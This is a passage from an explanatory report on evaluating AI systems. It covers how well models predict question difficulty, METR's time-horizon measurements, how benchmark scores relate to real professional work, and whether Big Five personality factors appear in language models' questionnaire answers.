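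The overall average of 0.28 includes some old, weak models, such as Llama 2 7B at 0.04, but newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, at 0.44, while GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The more advanced models tended to underestimate how much students would struggle, and their estimates clustered in a narrow range.

Asking a model to answer as a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects. Averaging its estimates across these roles and the ordinary prompt worked better and raised GPT-4.1 to 0.51.

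The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the human data, so their errors weren't just random. An exam board that used five models might therefore wrongly take their agreement as evidence that the estimate was reliable.

Li and co-authors also fitted the Rasch model to the models' right and wrong answers. The resulting difficulties matched human difficulty even less well than the models' explicit estimates did. Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models, which is understandable in a medical exam that rewards broad factual knowledge. But if nearly every model gets a question right, the data can't show whether it is slightly harder than another easy question. Part of the weak correlation may therefore come from exams that were too easy for the models.

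The models' predictions of their own mistakes were also close to guessing, so asking a model which questions it will fail is a poor substitute for testing it.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The difficulty of tasks for machines follows their difficulty for people much more closely in the work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured how long tasks took skilled people and asked whether that time predicts a model's success.

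They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest about 30 hours:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data to another format | 56 minutes |
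| Make a financial testing tool 30 times faster | 8 hours |

Professionals with about five years' experience on average made over 800 timed attempts, and each task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful ones. The models then attempted each task about eight times. METR's formula is the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−b(log h − log t)]).

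Here t is the human time for the task, and b measures how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, h was about 110 minutes. Models' horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than their horizons for 50% success. If the factor for o3 is five, it would complete about 80% of 22-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, about 20% of nine-hour tasks.

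Across the tasks, the logarithm of human time had a correlation of −0.91 with the models' average success rate, explaining about 83% of the variance. This correlation is far stronger than any in the studies of exam questions and word puzzles. Part of it comes from a sudden drop in success between the single-step tasks of under a minute and the longer ones.

Time may predict success so well because a long task usually has many steps, and each is a chance to fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that the success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. If so, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR found a bigger gap, as we would expect if some tasks are much harder for models than others of the same length.

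How long a task takes people depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the staff's times would predict. A manager who judges how hard a job is for a model by how long it takes her own experienced staff will therefore expect too much of the model.

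### How far does the relation extend?

The evidence is weakest for long tasks. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31. The other 26 times are estimates. If they are systematically too high or too low, the relation between human time and success on long tasks could be quite different from the published one.

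METR (2026) also warned against treating a horizon as precise. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger suite narrowed such intervals, but the best models have since come close to completing all of it. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR (2026) noted that the results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

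The relation is also uneven within the range METR measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve rises almost steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to grow tenfold again, to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume the relation will stay roughly linear for tasks longer than those in the suite.

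Horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. For questions about videos, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the length of the video was too weakly related to difficulty to give a horizon. This may be because a question about an hour-long film can depend on a single scene.

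Another study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), used 60,845 evaluations of models on tasks from the wider labour market. Success fell with task duration much more gradually than in METR's results, and the study concludes that errors in the durations are unlikely to explain the difference. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR writes in its note that the reason is still unknown.

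### How can both results be true?

Part of the explanation is that METR's tasks vary much more in difficulty than the questions in a school exam do. The longest task takes people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest.

We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of human time and that time explains 83% of the variance in machine difficulty across METR's full range. If we keep the same relation and the same scatter around it but take only part of the range, the correlation falls sharply:

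| Range of human times | Single tasks | Averages of ten tasks of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 30 hours | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 2 to 30 minutes | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The two lower figures for single tasks are similar to the better results for exam questions and the results for the Spelling Bee, so a weak correlation within one exam is compatible with a strong one across METR's suite. The real correlation for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes is probably below 0.46, given the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found.

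The last column shows the effect of averaging. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, but much of this variation cancels out in an average. Nguyen and Fithian found a related pattern in repeated attempts. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if its chances depended only on the task's length. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore mostly means that a model reliably completes some tasks of that length and reliably fails others. Human time can help someone estimate how many of a hundred one-hour programming tasks a model will complete, but it is a poor guide to which ones.

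How well human difficulty predicts machine difficulty also depends on the type of task. METR's tasks are mostly text-based, and many require a long chain of actions, so the time people take partly reflects the number of steps. A hard medical exam question may require only one obscure fact, which a model can recall as easily as a common one. The Spelling Bee depends on individual letters, but most language models process text in larger pieces.

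### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we shouldn't expect tasks to have the same order of difficulty for machines as for people. They reject what they call the linear model, which holds that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a being can do well with some and badly with others. Any single score would depend on how we divided up and weighted the tasks, and equally reasonable choices would give different rankings. In people, performance on an IQ test may correlate with a broader set of abilities, but people are only one species. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence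 "familiar" and expect machine intelligence to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make.

A bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways people can't see. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they are unintelligent. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a machine has the abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

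The best reply is that actual AI systems differ from one another in much simpler ways than all possible minds might. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but most measured abilities correlate strongly across language models. On METR's tasks, the successes of different models correlate at about 0.73 on average. Nguyen and Fithian also compared a formula that gives each system a single number for ability with METR's original formula, which adds a second number for how sharply the system's success falls as tasks get longer. The simpler formula predicted results on new groups of tasks better on 11 of 12 measures.

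This is good evidence that a single scale is useful for ranking AI systems on software tasks. It doesn't fully test whether one number is enough, because the second number covers only one way systems could differ. The scale also ranks machines against other machines. Two models can agree on which tasks are harder when people would order them differently, as the failures on "data" and "acai" suggest. The reply therefore does little to weaken the case against a common scale for people and machines.

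Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about arbitrary weights is weaker when someone has particular work in mind. A company that wants a model to fix software can weight tasks by how often they come up, but the resulting ranking may not help a company that wants a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that time horizons can vary by many orders of magnitude with the type of task.

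A failure on an easy task can matter a great deal even if it is poor evidence about a system's general intelligence. People often correct a careless mistake on a second try, but an AI system's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail. A user who sees a model fail at something easy should therefore expect it to fail again.

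## Do test scores predict real work for machines as they do for people?

Employers use mental tests to choose staff because the scores help predict who will do the job well, though less well than psychologists once thought. Language models' test scores are very good at predicting their scores on other tests, including tests built from professional work. They are much worse at predicting how much of that work a model can complete.

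### Tests and job performance in people

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised decades of research and estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. Their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, lists a newer estimate of 0.23.

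Suppose an employer hires the higher-scoring of two applicants. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the employer gets the better worker 67% of the time when the correlation between the two is 0.51, 60% when it is 0.31 and 57% when it is 0.23, compared with 50% when choosing at random.

Most of the revision concerns range restriction. If a firm hires only applicants with very high scores, its employees will have similar scores, and the small differences between them will say little about who works best. The correlation among employees will then be lower than it would have been among all the applicants. Psychologists correct for this with a standard formula. If r is the correlation among employees, and U is the applicants' standard deviation on the test divided by the employees', the estimated correlation among applicants is

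R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

With r = 0.25 and U = 1.5, the correction raises the correlation to 0.36. With U = 1.05, it is only 0.26.

Most studies don't report U, so earlier researchers averaged it over the studies that did and applied the average to all of them. But the studies that report U are mostly ones in which a firm tested applicants, hired some of them and measured their performance later, and in those studies the restriction can be severe. About 80% of all the studies tested people who already had the job and had been hired on other grounds. Their scores were usually spread out nearly as much as applicants' scores, so the average correction was far too large for these studies. Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but leave out the correction where there is no sound basis for estimating U.

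Some psychologists argue that leaving out the correction and ignoring job complexity makes mental ability look less useful than it is. The true correlation may therefore be somewhat above 0.31. It also varies between workplaces, and on the 2022 estimate it would be below 0.13 in about one setting in ten.

### Why an exam can stand for more than it tests

A bar exam doesn't test whether a candidate can find the right file, notice a missing page or ask what a vague instruction means. It doesn't need to, because nearly everyone who can pass the exam can do these things. Candidates also spend years preparing for it and pick up many untested skills along the way.

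A language model can score high on an exam because its developer trained it on far more exam-like text than a person could ever read, yet it may still not notice that a page is missing from a document. Exams for people can reasonably leave out the ordinary parts of a job, but those may be the parts that most need testing in machines.

A correlation across models doesn't measure this kind of gap. Suppose that five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on an exam and complete 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% of a firm's projects. The correlation is 1, but the best model fails 95% of the projects. This could happen if most projects need a skill that every model lacks. All the models would do badly overall, but those with higher exam scores might still do slightly better on the remaining projects.

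Psychologists distinguish tests that are signs of a general trait, such as reasoning tests, from tests that are samples of the job, such as typing a letter when applying for a typing job. In the revised estimates, the best predictors are mostly specific to the job. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, correlate with performance at 0.42, job knowledge tests at 0.40 and work samples at 0.33.

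Some evidence suggests that samples also work better for machines. Zhu describes a study in which Wan and co-authors built benchmarks for particular occupations and tested whether they predicted scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, better than general benchmarks did. The occupational benchmarks predicted scores at least as well in most comparisons, but the study covered only ten models.

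### Do economic benchmarks measure something of their own?

Zhu tested whether work-based benchmarks rank models exactly as exams do, in which case there would be little point in running both. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, captured on 6 July 2026. Each row of the leaderboard is a configuration, meaning one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. After Zhu removed configurations with too few scores, the data covered 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks.

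Zhu classed four of the twelve benchmarks as economic, meaning that they imitate paid work. In GDPval, the model produces finished work such as reports and spreadsheets. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, it completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. In τ²-Bench, it serves simulated customers, and in τ³-Banking, it carries out banking procedures described in a large collection of documents. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results come from those.

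Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. Parallel analysis supported only one factor. A single extracted factor accounts for all of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to see how dominant the first would be, and it accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

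Models' scores on this factor also rose with release date, which explained about half of their variance. When Zhu removed a straight-line trend from each benchmark, as Krakauer had done, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6% (95% confidence interval for the drop: −5.3 to 32.7), so the true drop could be zero or twice as large. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

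Zhu had set four hypotheses before looking at the data. One was that the drop would be at least 15 points, but it fell short by a tenth of a point. Another was that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor once the effect of release date was removed. This failed too, because parallel analysis again supported only one factor.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. A harder version of Terminal-Bench (0.82) and a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers (0.69) also loaded heavily on it. Zhu had not classed either as economic, so whatever the factor measures isn't limited to paid work.

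### Why prediction gave a different answer

Zhu's fourth hypothesis was about prediction. Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and used the other eleven benchmarks to predict its scores for models that had not been used to fit the prediction. One method used the average of the eleven scores as a single index of ability. The other used three factors, re-estimated each time.

With ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, the single index explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the single index reduced the average squared error by 0.037, or about a sixth (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks but uncertain for τ²-Bench.

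So the economic benchmarks form no factor of their own, but several factors predict them better than one index does. An invented example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose four economic and eight academic benchmarks correlate at 0.85 within each group and 0.75 between the groups. The average correlation is then about 0.80, very close to Zhu's figure, even though the benchmarks form two distinct groups.

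The second eigenvalue in this example is 0.68. Zhu's was 0.91, and random data of the same size could produce one as high as 1.57, so parallel analysis would miss the second group. But the average of the other eleven benchmarks would explain 73% of the variance in an economic benchmark, and separate averages for the two groups would explain 81%. A rule for counting factors has to ignore small patterns because many of them are due to chance, but a small pattern can still improve predictions if it also holds for new models.

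Several factors predicted better than the single index with both linear methods that Zhu tried, but worse with both methods based on decision trees. A tree divides the models into groups by checking, for example, whether a factor score is above 0.5, and predicts a single value for each group. It needs many divisions to approximate a straight line, and many more when the outcome depends on a sum of three factors. With fewer than 80 models to learn from at a time, the trees probably fitted noise. They did worse than the linear methods even with the single index, so their results are weak evidence against the extra factors.

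The prediction result is also weaker evidence about economic benchmarks than it first appears. The three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks slightly more, by 0.048 on average. When Zhu removed one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Removing all four together would show whether exams alone predict work-like tasks. Zhu identifies this as the stronger test but did not run it.

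Even so, 77% is a lot of variance. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, compared with 0.31 or less between mental ability and job performance in people. Part of the difference arises because human studies usually measure how people did in their actual jobs, while Zhu's outcomes are other benchmarks, run by the same organisation in the same way.

The correlation also depends on the range of ability among the models compared. The leaderboard includes models too weak for anyone to consider for demanding work, but a buyer usually chooses among the few best. If the index varies a third as much among those few as across the leaderboard, the range restriction formula, with r = 0.88 and U = 1/3, gives a correlation of about 0.52. A buyer who picks the higher-scoring of two models would then get the better one 67% of the time instead of 84%. The restricted correlation is about as high as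 Schmidt and Hunter's old figure for people, but much lower than the 0.88 for the whole leaderboard.

Individual models can also score far from the prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick scored much lower on GDPval than predicted from their other scores, while a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.3 scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than predicted.

### What maintainers think of code that passes the tests

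Programming provides one of the best comparisons between an automatic score and the judgment of people who would have to maintain the code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, which counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. In practice, a project's maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to accept it.

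For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without being told who wrote them. Each model attempted 95 problems. On average, the models' changes passed the tests for 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have accepted changes for only about 21%.

The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raised the average to a little over 30%. The adjusted rate was still 24 points below the test score, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem at all.

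The comparison doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had only one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The gap seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but this trend mostly disappeared when METR considered only the models that were the best available when they were released.

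Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a test to check one particular change, so it may reject a different solution that works just as well. The maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests and found a valid change for 1 problem in 27. In this study at least, the tests were too generous much more often than they were too strict.

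Test scores could still identify the better of two models, but five models are too few to estimate the correlation between test scores and acceptance. Even if the observed correlation were 0.90, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.09 to 0.99. Similar test scores can also hide differences in quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, a negligible difference, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

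### Finished projects

In the benchmarks closest to ordinary employment, models produce a complete piece of work and people judge it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. They judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be at least as good as the professional's.

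In the same month, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best model succeeded on 2.5% of projects. They had bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work and whether it was as good as the freelancer's.

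Both benchmarks consist of real professional work and compare the model with a paid human, so the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% must come mainly from the choice of work. GDPval tasks come with all the necessary information and often require a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The freelance projects often require the model to operate design or video software and check the result by looking at it or listening to it. A claim that AI can do half of professional work, or almost none of it, therefore means little unless it describes the work.

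Human judgment also has limits. Two experts judging the same GDPval work agreed only 71% of the time, which means many of the results were close. Evaluators of the freelance projects agreed more than 94% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

Results on the freelance projects have improved quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, less than eight months after the benchmark's release. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the improvement comes from a better setup, which gave the newer models over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and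 a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

Small differences between these scores shouldn't be taken seriously. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is five projects out of 240. Success rates didn't fall for projects that took people longer, although they did on METR's software tasks.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, and the result shows clearly how a score can rank models well and still misstate their level. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ones. Its makers had adjusted it so that its average matched the human figure for four earlier models. On two newer models, it was far too generous:

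| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator instead of the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current models are weak at operating that kind of software. The judge therefore tends to miss the same faults as the models it is judging. A researcher could still use the judge to tell which of two models is better, but a firm could not rely on it to decide how many freelancers it needs.

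### Current levels of success

By late 2026 the best models scored near the maximum on some exam-like benchmarks but much lower on professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems.

Agents' Last Exam has 122 tasks with checkable results, drawn from 55 branches of industry. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, passing 45.9% of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. With credit for partly completed tasks, their scores rise to 77.4% and 73.1%. Partial credit can help a person do well on an exam, but a client may have no use for a partly correct tax return.

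Six tasks separate the first and sixth models on this leaderboard, and chance could easily produce a larger gap. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 5.5 points above Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure. It also passed more than twice as often as Fable on a set of legal assignments where a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, means a score of zero. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that one good model's lead over another can depend heavily on the kind of work and on how strictly people mark it.

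The variation within one workplace can be just as large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35% at starting the training, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Relying on the overall rate alone would lead a manager to trust the agents too little with monitoring and too much with writing that code.

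| Work | Who judged it | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 220 professional tasks (2025) | Experts in each occupation | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index, 240 freelance projects (2026) | Trained evaluators and specialists | 15.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, 122 professional tasks (2026) | Checks on the finished result | 45.9% |
| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours (October 2026) | OpenAI's own estimate | 46% |

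The figures aren't directly comparable, because each uses a different standard of success and the GDPval result is for a much older model than the others.

An employer's standard may be higher than any of these, and a model can lead a general ranking without being good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

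### From a complete question to a real request

Nearly all these tests also resemble exams in that someone has already worked out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third such benchmark to go together with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

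Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their tasks leave out conversations with colleagues and knowledge that nobody has written down. The model gets a single attempt, with everything it needs in the instructions. Models performed worse when they were given less of the context.

Professional licensing exams have this limitation in an extreme form. A question in a medical exam gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, and one of the listed answers is correct. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may not mention their stiff neck because they don't know it matters. They may also misunderstand a good answer or ignore it. A model could answer every exam question correctly and still leave many users no better off. To find out whether a model helps, researchers have to compare what happens to its users with what happens to people who had no access to it.

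A firm can get a rough estimate of how well a model would do its work more cheaply, by testing the model on past jobs and having the people who usually judge such work assess the results. If the model completes 20 of 50 jobs to their satisfaction, the true rate for similar jobs is probably between 28 and 54%. That range is wide, but it is an estimate of the model's success rate on the firm's own work, unlike a score of 98% on a mathematics benchmark.

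## Do human personality factors appear in language models' answers?

When language models answer personality questionnaires as themselves, their answers mostly don't fall into the Big Five groups found in people. The groups can appear when a model answers on behalf of many people described to it, and some recent models reproduce them fairly well. But these answers mainly measure what the model knows about people, and much of the disagreement among researchers comes from reading them as evidence of the model's own personality.

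### Agreeing with opposites

In 2023 Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a questionnaire of 50 Big Five statements and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. All three models tended to agree both with statements that describe a trait, such as "I am extraverted", and with their opposites, such as "I am introverted".

To measure this tendency, Sühr and his co-authors compared the average answers to the two kinds of statement. On a five-point scale, a researcher normally scores an "opposite" statement by subtracting the answer from 6, so that a high score always means more of the trait. If T is the average answer to the statements that describe a trait and F the average answer to the opposite ones, the agree bias is

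T − (6 − F) = T + F − 6.

A consistent person who answers 4 to one kind of statement and 2 to the other has a bias of zero, and someone who answers 5 to everything has a bias of 4. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had about 1.5. A model would get a bias of 1.5 if, for example, its answers averaged 4.25 for one kind of statement and 3.25 for the other. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of the people, which is high but within the human range.

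On a balanced scale, a trait score can completely hide a bias toward agreeing. A respondent who answers 4, "agree", to all ten statements scores 4 on each of the five about extraversion and 6 − 4 = 2 on each of the five about introversion, which are reverse-scored. The average is an ordinary-looking 3. Researchers have to look at the two halves of the scale separately to see the bias.

A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content can look like a trait if the scale has unequal numbers of statements describing the trait and its opposite. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every statement, and statements describing the opposite are reverse-scored. The model scores 3.4 on openness if seven statements describe openness and three describe its opposite. It scores 2.6 on neuroticism if three statements describe neuroticism and seven describe calmness. A stronger tendency to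 agree would raise the first score and lower the second, so openness and neuroticism scores would correlate at −1 across a group of models that differed only in this tendency.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, separating each respondent's answers into a trait and a bias. The difference between a respondent's agreement with items that describe the trait and with items that describe its opposite reflects the trait, and the sum of the two reflects the bias. People differed from one another mainly in the trait, while models differed mainly in the bias. The models clustered near the middle of the scale on all five traits.

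Five of the 56 models, most of them small, gave every statement the same number. Without those five, answers to opposite statements still correlated positively across models, at 0.55 to 0.74. The correlations were weaker among the ten proprietary models, but still positive and well outside the human range. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion.

Sühr and his co-authors suggest that the bias may come from training on human feedback, because the people who rate a model's replies may prefer replies that agree with them. This could explain a mild tendency to agree, but it is less convincing for a model that picks the same number for all 300 statements. Such a model may be unable to do the task.

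### The search for five factors

Sühr and his co-authors then used a second questionnaire, the BFI-2, which has 12 statements for each trait. To get varied answers, they gave each model 100 short persona prompts, such as one describing a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. In one setting, they presented each statement in a new conversation. In another, the model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation. In a third, they used no personas, fixed the first answer and let the model continue from there. Each setting produced 100 completed questionnaires per model.

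None of the models reproduced the human pattern of loadings in any setting. In people, opposite statements have loadings of opposite sign. GPT-4's answers showed some of this separation. Llama 2's answers without personas had two components instead of five.

When the language models had their earlier answers in context, the five-factor model had a CFI of 0.32 for Llama 2, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. The human figure, from the 50-item questionnaire, was 0.71. This is also far below the usual target of 0.95, so missing the target doesn't by itself distinguish machines from people. Stronger evidence of a difference came from splitting each trait into its three sub-scales and adding a factor for the tendency to agree. The fit to the human data then became acceptable or very nearly so, but the software couldn't find a solution for any of the language models.

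Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 two questionnaires about 400 times each, without personas and at randomly chosen temperatures. They compared the answers with those of 365 people in the UK. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six traits, including honesty-humility. The other measures "dark" traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty.

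The six-factor model fitted the human answers moderately well, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5, it gave correlations between factors greater than 1, which is impossible, and for the older GPT-4 the software found no solution. The newer GPT-4 gave the same answer to some statements every time, so the researchers couldn't analyse its answers. When they let the software look for factors without specifying any in advance, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, so it grouped statements by wording rather than content.

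In people, honesty-humility correlated at −0.33 to −0.57 with the four dark traits. The correlations were weaker in the older GPT-4, at −0.22 to −0.24, and all positive in GPT-3.5, at 0.40 or 0.41. One influence, such as a response bias, probably affected all four scales in GPT-3.5, because four different traits would hardly produce such similar correlations. The positive correlations are therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 was more sadistic in the runs in which it was more honest. GPT-3.5 also scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, so a researcher who looked only at the averages might have reported that the model was dangerous.

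These results are weaker evidence about how models differ from one another, because one person's repeated answers might not produce the human factors either. Peereboom and colleagues accept that their analysis treats each model as a population. They argue that even if a model is more like an individual, honesty and the dark traits should still correlate negatively. This argument is unreliable because a correlation within one individual can have the opposite sign from the correlation across people. For example, faster typists tend to make fewer errors, even though each person makes more errors when typing faster.

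### Why did other researchers find valid scores?

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached much more favourable conclusions about some of Google's PaLM models. They combined 50 personas with five ways of introducing each statement and five ways of presenting the answer options to create 1,250 simulated respondents. Each respondent took two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related traits. For each statement, the researchers recorded the option to which the model gave the highest probability, instead of having it write an answer.

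They then checked whether each trait score on one questionnaire correlated with the score for the same trait on the other, and by how much this exceeded its correlations with different traits. They wanted an average lead of at least 0.40:

| Model | Correlation with the same trait | Average lead over other traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
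| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The Flan versions had extra training to follow instructions, and the numbers are parameter counts in billions. The result depends heavily on the model, and a researcher who used the same method on only the first model would have concluded that the scores were meaningless. The peer-reviewed version is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* says 18 models were tested.

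Sühr and colleagues took their personas from this study, so the personas can't explain why they disagreed. They suggest that PaLM may have been better at simulating a range of people, or that the longer questionnaire may have helped. It had 60 statements per trait, compared with 12 in the BFI-2. If statements about a trait correlate with one another at 0.20, a 12-statement scale has an internal consistency of 0.75 and a 60-statement scale has 0.94.

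Serapio-García and colleagues mostly examined total scores, whereas Sühr's team tested whether the individual statements grouped as they do in people. Answers can have high internal consistency without grouping that way. In Sühr's experiments, GPT-4 had an average internal consistency of 0.92 when it could see its earlier answers, higher than the human 0.87. If all 60 statements correlated with one another at 0.49 after reverse scoring, every 12-statement scale would have an internal consistency of 0.92, but the answers would contain one factor instead of five.

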